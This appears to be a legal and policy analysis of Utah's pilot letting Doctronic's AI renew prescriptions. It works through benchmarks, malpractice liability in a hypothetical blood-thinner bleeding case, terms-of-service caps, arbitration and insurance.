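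The review would be most useful if reviewers judged each case before seeing the software's answer, so that it couldn't sway them. For at least a sample of cases, they would check the patient's full health record for anything the interview missed. They would also track which patients were later hospitalized, because two physicians can agree on a renewal that turns out badly.

### An ideal physician, a typical one or another AI

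Whether these results are good enough depends on which physician the software is compared with. The Medical Licensing Board and the College of Physicians describe one who reconsiders the dose, the side effects and the need for the drug at each renewal. Software that works from a patient's memory and a pharmacy history falls short of that standard. The office's memorandum compares the software with a busier physician, who glances at each request in a queue and approves it. The software may well be more thorough than that physician. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that it checks for drug interactions on every renewal, which a tired clinician might skip.

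A court would not adopt either comparison as it stands. The standard of care doesn't require an ideal physician, but it also doesn't excuse carelessness just because it is common. A short interview probably meets the standard for a stable patient renewing an allergy spray, but probably not for someone on apixaban with no recent kidney test. The office's own proposal to require current test results for apixaban would help a patient's expert explain why.

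In its proposal to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Doctronic promised that renewals with AI would "meet or exceed traditional clinical standards". Eric Bressman and other experts also want AI to meet rigorous standards similar to those for human doctors, according to the Associated Press. The Utah Department of Commerce gave an assurance in April that the pilot was operating at the standard of care, but it based this on physician review, so the assurance will not apply to renewals that no physician sees.

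For policy, the typical physician is a fairer benchmark than the ideal one, as long as someone measures what typical physicians do. The state could give Doctronic's cases to ordinary Utah clinics and see how often their clinicians would renew, ask for a test or miss a problem. It should also count the patients who would have gone without their medicine if the software hadn't been available. The State of Utah's slides report that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If an independent review confirmed this, it would be useful evidence, but the physicians and the AI could still be missing the same blood tests.

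The third possible benchmark is another AI. If a rival product could retrieve a patient's latest potassium result in seconds, it would be harder to call software careful when it only asked her whether she had had the test. This standard would rise as the technology improved, whereas a comparison with busy physicians could let software repeat their shortcuts. But applying this standard requires several systems and a shared set of test cases. Utah now has agreements with Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI to renew prescriptions, and their drug lists at least partly overlap, so the state could begin by giving all three the same patients' records and comparing the answers.

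## Who is liable when an AI renewal harms a patient

A patient injured by an AI renewal has to work out whom to sue, even when the renewal clearly fell below the standard of care. There are up to seven possible defendants: Doctronic, its physician group, any physician who reviewed the renewal, the named prescriber, the clinician who first prescribed the drug, the pharmacist and the state.

### A blood thinner and a bleeding stomach

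Suppose a 70-year-old man in Utah takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Apixaban is on Doctronic's formulary. It prevents clots, so its main danger is bleeding. The man's stools have been black for a week, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. He is down to his last pill, so he asks Doctronic for a renewal and gets a 30-day supply. Nine days later he has a severe hemorrhage and spends a week in the hospital.

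A careful clinician who knew about the black stools would have sent the patient for an examination and a blood count that day, and someone there would have decided whether he should keep taking apixaban. Simply refusing the renewal would have been dangerous too, because stopping apixaban suddenly raises the risk of a stroke. The mistake was to renew the prescription and leave him at home while he was bleeding.

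Causation is easier to prove here than in many malpractice cases. Apixaban mostly leaves the body within a few days, so without the renewal the patient would have had little of it in his blood on the ninth day. A defendant could reply that his stomach might have bled anyway. That reply would be stronger if he had pills left over from an earlier prescription, because he could have kept taking the drug without the renewal.

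The strength of his claim depends largely on what the software asked and how he answered. In May, the state proposed that Doctronic ask about black stools before every apixaban refill and send any "yes" to a physician. If he answered yes and the software renewed the drug anyway, Doctronic would have almost no way to argue that the decision was sound. If the software never asked, his lawyer could show that the state had warned the company in writing. If it asked and he said no, his claim would be weak, and a jury could hold him partly at fault.

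The records should show which of these happened. In Schedule B of its agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy, Doctronic promised to log every decision point, to have a second AI review every patient interaction, and to issue real-time alerts about dangerous cases. The patient could demand those logs in a lawsuit. If the monitoring system flagged his conversation and nobody acted, that would be a separate failure, and probably easier to explain to a jury than a flaw in the software's medical reasoning.

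### What the agreement does for him, and for the state

Sections 4(D) and 6(B)(3) of the agreement preserve the patient's existing remedies but create no new claims. Section 4(D) covers the remedies of anyone harmed by the AI, whoever the defendant is, while section 6(B)(3) covers only remedies against Doctronic.

Section 6(B)(2) may be more useful to him, because Doctronic accepts there that it is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. He probably couldn't sue for breach of that promise, since courts seldom let members of the public enforce a government contract they didn't sign. But he could offer it as evidence if Doctronic tried to put all the blame on a physician.

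In section 8, Doctronic agreed to hold the office and the Division of Professional Licensing harmless. If an injured patient sued either agency and won, Doctronic would have to cover the agency's losses, as far as it could afford to. The clause doesn't reduce what the patient can recover. It also doesn't cover anyone else, so a physician who lets her name be used on a renewal would need a similar promise in her own contract.

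He would be unlikely to win against the state in any phase. The AI Policy Act includes protection for the state, and Utah's Governmental Immunity Act generally keeps the state immune when an injury arises from a decision to grant or withhold a license, approval or similar authorization, or from a careless inspection. The Medical Licensing Board's letter of April 2026 would show that officials had heard the objections, but this immunity doesn't depend on whether anyone warned them.

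He would also have to name the right companies, and a careful lawyer would name all those involved. The agreement is with Doctronic, LLC, but Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in late November 2026, are a contract with Doctronic, Inc. The physicians work through separate professional companies known in the terms as Doctronic Physicians Group.

### Phase One: a physician approved the renewal

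During Phase One, the patient's best claim is against the physician who approved the renewal. The Utah Supreme Court held in *Jeffs v. West* (2012) that a clinician who prescribes a drug must take reasonable care even toward people who are not her patients, because prescribing can hurt them. A physician who authorizes apixaban for a patient clearly owes that patient at least the same care.

She might say that the software's summary contained nothing about bleeding. That is a weak defense if the patient was never asked, because a careful physician would notice that omission for someone on a blood thinner. Her defense is much stronger if he reported black stools and the summary omitted them, in which case most of the blame moves to Doctronic.

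The physician group would be liable for the reviewing physician's negligence if she was its employee. If she was an independent contractor, the patient would usually have to show that the group itself was careless, for example by giving her more files than she could read. If the named prescriber did not do the review, the claim against that prescriber is weak, because another doctor made the decision.

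Doctronic would remain a defendant. Someone else's later mistake normally relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability only if nobody could have foreseen it. Doctronic would struggle to argue that here, because physicians sometimes miss things when they review a machine's recommendations.

A patient could sue the pharmacist, but the claim would not be promising. In *Schaerrer v. Stewart's Plaza Pharmacy* (2003), the Utah Supreme Court held that a pharmacist who properly fills a physician's prescription is not strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for the drug's dangers. In *Downing v. Hyland Pharmacy* (2008), the court let a negligence claim proceed against a pharmacy accused of dispensing a diet drug after its withdrawal from the market. A Utah pharmacist can therefore be liable for ignoring a danger he knew about, even if he filled the prescription exactly as written.

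In this case the order was for the same drug at the same dose as before, and nothing about it looked wrong. The claim against the pharmacist would be stronger if the man had mentioned black stools at the counter, or if the pharmacy's records showed a new prescription for naproxen, a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely. Without a fact like that, the pharmacist acted as a careful pharmacist would have.

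The cardiologist who first prescribed apixaban took no part in the renewal. Doctronic has two weeks to report a renewal to the patient's usual doctor, so the report could arrive after the hemorrhage. If the cardiologist had received it right away and knew the patient had a history of ulcers, he could argue that she should have called him. Otherwise, he would have very little basis for a claim against her.

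The patient may still have to consider suing the reviewing physician, because in Utah each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury put the patient's losses at $1 million and assigned 60% of the fault to the physician, 30% to Doctronic and 10% to the patient, the physician would owe $600,000 and Doctronic $300,000. If the physician couldn't pay, Doctronic would not have to make up the difference.

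Juries can also assign fault to people who are not in the case. If Doctronic persuaded the jury that the cardiologist was 20% to blame for letting the prescription lapse, the plaintiff could not recover that 20% of his damages unless he had also sued her. A jury can't assign fault to the software, so anyone who wants to blame the AI has to identify a person or company that was careless with it.

### Phase Three: no physician saw the case

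If the patient's renewal comes in Phase Three and falls outside the sample that physicians review, nobody with a medical license has read his answers. He therefore has no reviewing physician to sue, the defendant against whom he would have had the strongest claim in Phase One.

The obvious person for the patient to sue instead is the physician named as the prescriber. The Division has promised not to discipline her for lending her name, but that promise doesn't stop the patient from suing her for malpractice. Her first defense would be that she owed him no duty of care because she had never heard of him. Doctronic weakens that defense by telling patients in its terms that they have a physician-patient relationship with the physician of record and that each renewal is "the practice of medicine by that physician", whether or not she reviews it.

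A court would probably find that the physician owed the patient a duty of care, because she agreed to have her name on the orders and the software was acting under what the company's terms call her protocol. The terms alone wouldn't ordinarily create that duty, since she isn't a party to them and a company can't usually bind someone else by announcing a duty to a customer.

It is harder to say what the physician did wrong. If she wrote the protocol and left out any question about bleeding, the patient has a strong case. If she never read the protocol, he could argue that no careful physician would authorize blood thinners that way. If the protocol was good but the software ignored it, her only mistake may have been accepting the job. Expert witnesses would then have to say whether careful physicians accept such jobs, and there is no settled custom for them to describe.

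The physician group faces similar questions about its own conduct, such as how it chose the protocol and how it followed up on problems that the monthly samples revealed. If it employed the named prescriber, it would also be liable for her negligence.

Doctronic becomes the main defendant, and a court could judge its software in two ways. It could ask whether the company was careful in designing, testing and monitoring the software. The patient would then need software experts and internal test records, and Doctronic could win by showing that it had tested thoroughly and that errors like this one were very rare. Or the court could ask whether a careful physician with the same information would have renewed the drug. A careful physician would not have renewed it for a man who had just reported black stools. Under this approach, Doctronic couldn't excuse the error by proving that its software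 is right 99% of the time, just as a physician can't excuse one bad decision that way.

Under the second approach, a company would be liable for its software's mistakes even if it did everything reasonable to make the software safe. The objection is that this is close to strict liability, while negligence is about people's conduct. But employers are already liable in this way. A hospital that carefully hires, trains and supervises a nurse is still liable when she is negligent, and it is hard to see why a company should avoid that liability by replacing her with software.

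Doctronic has also largely accepted the clinical standard, through its promises in Schedule B and the telehealth duties it took on for its software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May memorandum that Doctronic is, in practice, "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". None of this binds a court, but it would make it awkward for Doctronic to ask for a lower standard than a doctor's.

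The claims against the pharmacist and the cardiologist change little between the phases. The pharmacist may be the only professional who handled the renewal, but he is no more likely to know about the black stools.

### Whether Doctronic is a health care provider

Utah's Health Care Malpractice Act sets special rules for malpractice suits against a "health care provider", a term that covers hospitals, physicians, pharmacists and members of many other professions. It also covers companies that cause health care "to be rendered", and others who provide similar services.

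Software can't be a provider under the act, because the definition covers only people and organizations. Doctronic probably is one, since it arranges for patients to get prescriptions for a fee. The definition includes causing care to be rendered, and that wording fits a company that arranges for physicians to treat people fairly well. An opponent could point out that the act mostly lists licensed professions and facilities, and that Doctronic has no medical license. Doctronic also describes itself in its terms for video visits as a technology platform and not the treating provider.

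The answer determines which rules apply to the suit against the company. Legislators sometimes revise the act, so the details below are its long-standing provisions.

| | If Doctronic is a provider | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Before suing | He must give 90 days' notice and take the claim to a review panel | He can go straight to court |
| Deadline | Two years after he discovers the injury, and no more than four years after the renewal | Usually four years for negligence, or two years from discovery for a defective product |
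| Pain and suffering | At most $450,000 | No general limit |
| Agreement to arbitrate | He must receive a written explanation and can cancel within 10 days | Ordinary contract law |

The cap applies to pain and suffering and similar losses, not to medical bills or lost wages. If a jury awarded him $600,000 for pain and suffering, the cap would reduce the award by $150,000. The Utah Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2015) that the cap cannot apply to wrongful death, so it would not limit his family's damages if the hemorrhage killed him.

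The review panel usually includes a lawyer, a member of the public and a professional from the defendant's own field. Its opinion isn't binding, and in 2019 the Utah Supreme Court struck down a rule that had let an unfavorable opinion keep some claims out of court. The Division of Professional Licensing, which runs these panels, also signed Doctronic's agreement, and Doctronic has promised to protect the division from claims. A fair hearing is still possible, but a patient could reasonably ask that someone else choose the panel. It's also unclear which profession the expert should come from when the claim is about software.

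Doctronic has good reason to want provider status because of the cap and the short deadline, but the patient might prefer that it not have that status. His claims against the physician and the pharmacist fall under the act either way, so his safest course is to follow the act's procedure and meet the shorter deadline for all three defendants.

### Treating the software as a defective product

In a product liability claim, the patient would not have to prove that Doctronic was careless. Under Utah law, a seller can be strictly liable for a product with a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. An interview for people on blood thinners that does not cover bleeding could be a design defect.

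Courts have traditionally applied product liability law to physical goods and have been slow to extend it to information and services, but that has begun to change. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims over a chatbot proceed, but only where they concerned flaws in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind Utah courts.

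Doctronic's best answer would be that it provides a service rather than a product. Patients pay $4 for a decision about their medicine and never receive a copy of the software. Courts generally don't hold doctors or hospitals strictly liable for treatment. This answer is also consistent with the company's position on federal law, which is that its renewals are medical practice. But if the software were a medical device, as several of Doctronic's critics believe, the company would have a harder time arguing that the software isn't a product.

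Utah also presumes that a product has no defect if its design conformed to government standards for the industry. Doctronic might argue that Schedule B is such a standard. That argument shouldn't succeed, because Schedule B is one company's own proposal, and section 3(D) of the agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy rules out any state endorsement of the technology.

If Doctronic is a provider, even a good product claim would probably face the malpractice act's cap and deadline, because the act covers any suit against a provider for injuries from health care, whatever the legal theory. The claim would help the patient most if Doctronic persuaded the court that it isn't a provider.

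### Broken rules as evidence of negligence

The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, though Utah waived its own rules. A patient's lawyer would want to tell the jury about any broken rule, because in Utah violating a safety law is evidence of negligence if the law is meant to protect people like the patient from the kind of harm the patient suffered. The defendant can try to excuse the violation.

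The licensing law meets that test reasonably well, because a state licenses prescribers partly so that patients don't get dangerous drugs from people who can't judge the danger. It is harder to prove that the missing license caused the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that practicing without a license was not in itself evidence of negligence, since an unlicensed practitioner may treat a patient perfectly well. The connection is closer in Phase Three, because the law calls for a licensed person to make the decision, no licensed person made it, and almost any licensed person would have stopped the renewal because of the black stools.

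Doctronic would answer that it broke no licensing law, because section 15(A) of the agreement permitted the renewals. The patient would reply that in section 15(B) Utah only promised not to enforce the rules, and that section 4(D) says the agreement does not affect his own remedies. If the court accepts that Utah had the power to grant the permission, Doctronic probably wins this point.

Utah's permission doesn't change how the federal misbranding rule applies, but patients can't enforce that rule directly. Courts disagree on whether patients can use a violation to prove negligence. Some refuse because that comes close to private enforcement of the federal drug act.

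Utah's 2024 AI law bars a business from defending itself by blaming generative AI for a violation, but only under the consumer protection statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. The main one, the Consumer Sales Practices Act, excludes claims for personal injury. The rule might help if Doctronic's AI misled people about the price or about who reviews their renewals. An injured patient doesn't need it in a malpractice claim, because no rule of negligence law excuses a company just because its software made the mistake.

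### The terms that capped claims at $200

Patients who used the service in its first months agreed to terms meant to rule out most of this liability. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy quoted the terms as saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section of the terms said that the services created no doctor-patient relationship, and disclaimed liability for harm from delayed care or from misunderstanding what the AI wrote.

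The terms also limited any claim to $200 or the fees the patient had paid in the past six months, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a man who renewed apixaban every 30 days would have paid $24 in six months, so his limit would have been $200. Only a patient with more than 50 renewals in that time, such as one renewing nine drugs every month, would have had a higher limit.

A Utah court would probably have refused to enforce the cap against him. Utah courts generally uphold agreements to give up negligence claims in advance, for example over a ski race, but they make an exception for services of great public importance. The test for this exception, set out in *Berry v. Greater Park City Co.* (2007), comes from a California case about a hospital that made patients sign away their right to sue. Still, even an unenforceable cap can discourage injured patients who read it from calling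 a lawyer.

The office proposed that Doctronic remove the malpractice sentence without replacing it, stop denying a doctor-patient relationship for AI renewals, and stop applying the cap to them. It asked for similar changes to three other numbered provisions. In Doctronic's *Terms of Service* as they stood in late June, two of those numbers belong to a ban on relying on the service without a physician's prompt review and a section on having a primary care doctor. If the earlier provisions were similar, a patient who took the pills Doctronic had authorized could have been in breach of his contract with the company.

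By late June, Doctronic had removed the malpractice sentence from its terms and confirmed in them that the physician of record has a relationship with each renewal patient. The $200 cap and the remaining disclaimers about medical advice applied only to the free chatbot. The November version kept these changes and also listed errors in the renewal process and negligent design of the technology among the claims for which a patient need not indemnify the company.

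The new terms are a large improvement, but they still limit what a patient could recover. Doctronic replaced the $200 cap with one that limits its total liability for a renewal to the coverage limits of the insurance that it or the physician group carries. The terms don't state the amount, so patients agree to the cap without knowing what it is. The state had asked only that the old cap not apply, and Doctronic complied with that request.

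The wording protects only "the Company", meaning Doctronic, Inc., so it doesn't limit what the physician group or the named prescriber might owe him. But it also leaves in place a general exclusion of "consequential" and "incidental" damages, with no exception for renewals. Doctronic could argue that a hospital bill is a consequence of the renewal and is therefore excluded. A court would very likely reject this argument for a bodily injury, and the terms apply only as far as the law allows.

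A patient who knowingly gave false or materially incomplete answers might also have to cover Doctronic's costs. This could affect someone who denied having black stools because he was afraid of losing his medicine.

The biggest remaining obstacle is arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute without a jury. Patients who accept the terms agree to arbitration unless they mail an opt-out notice to San Francisco within 30 days, which few people who want a refill will do. The terms also require patients to try to settle informally first and bar them from joining a class action.

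If Doctronic is a health care provider, the patient could argue that it didn't follow Utah's rules for arbitration with patients, which require a written explanation and a right to cancel. Doctronic would answer that the Federal Arbitration Act, which its terms invoke, overrides state rules that single out arbitration. The arbitration clause covers disputes between the patient and "the Company", so his claims against the physicians might go to court while his claim against Doctronic went to an arbitrator. In each proceeding, the defendant could then blame the absent party. If the patient died, his family could probably avoid arbitration, because the Utah Supreme Court held in *Bybee v. Abdulla* (2008) that a patient's agreement to arbitrate did not bind his heirs in a wrongful death suit.

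The new terms may not cover every early patient. Someone who renewed a drug in February and never used the site again agreed only to the old version. Doctronic could in theory still invoke the $200 cap against that patient, although its regulator had called the cap inconsistent with the pilot.

### The insurance behind the promise

Doctronic has tied its liability to its insurance, so the policy matters more to patients now than it did in January. The company has said it has malpractice cover for its AI, but neither its terms nor the state's published answers on liability identify the insurer or give the policy's limits or exclusions.

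The Utah Office of AI Policy writes in its FAQ that its agreements require companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to self-insure, before they enroll any patients. It also says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. Neither requirement is in the agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025. The office may be describing its later agreements, or it may have imposed the conditions separately, since section 6(B)(1) obliges Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the office prescribes. The FAQ's list of changes to Doctronic's contract doesn't include insurance.

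The new cap would be unclear if Doctronic ever chose to self-insure, because a self-insured company pays claims from its own money and has no policy limit. Doctronic might then argue that the cap was zero, while a patient would argue that there was no cap. A court would probably side with the patient, because courts read unclear terms against the company that wrote them.

The policy's exclusions could matter as much as its limits. Malpractice policies often exclude illegal acts or work outside the insured person's license. If Doctronic's policy has such an exclusion, and a court decides that a Phase Three renewal was unlicensed practice or misbranding, the insurer could refuse to pay a claim over the kind of renewal the pilot was meant to test. A policy written for AI prescribing may well address this, but that can't be confirmed without reading it.

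The company, the group and the physicians may also share one insurance limit, and two serious hemorrhages in the same year could use up a shared limit of $1 million. A named prescriber should ask whether the limit is shared before she agrees to the role, since a patient who can't collect from Doctronic has a strong reason to sue her. Utah could answer most of these questions by publishing the policy, or at least its limits and main exclusions.

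### Later agreements, and no test case yet

Utah's second agreement, with Legion Health, appears to have much the same liability terms. According to a summary by the Utah Office of AI Policy, the state waived some enforcement by the Division but no liability, and patients keep their legal remedies. The FAQ describes the same approach for the whole program, including Nolla Health's acne prescriptions.

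Legion's agreement is stricter than Doctronic's about how often physicians must agree with the software, and the difference could matter in court. Physicians must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, before it moves on. Doctronic's contract sets no such figure. If Doctronic reached Phase Three with a lower rate and then renewed apixaban for a bleeding patient, the patient's lawyer could cite Legion's thresholds as evidence of what the state thought safe for another company. Doctronic would reply that the two agreements cover different drugs, which is true, but there is little reason to hold blood thinners to a looser standard than antidepressants.

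No court had tested these liability questions when Michelle Mello commented on them in June, and by early December no news outlet had reported a lawsuit over a Doctronic renewal. This is unsurprising, since fewer than 600 renewals had been completed, all after a physician's review.

There could also be a claim that the public doesn't know about, because arbitration is usually private. Doctronic must tell the state about legal action against it within 30 days of the agreement's end. That report was due on November 23 if the agreement lapsed on October 24, but it may not be due until late 2027 if the office extended the agreement.
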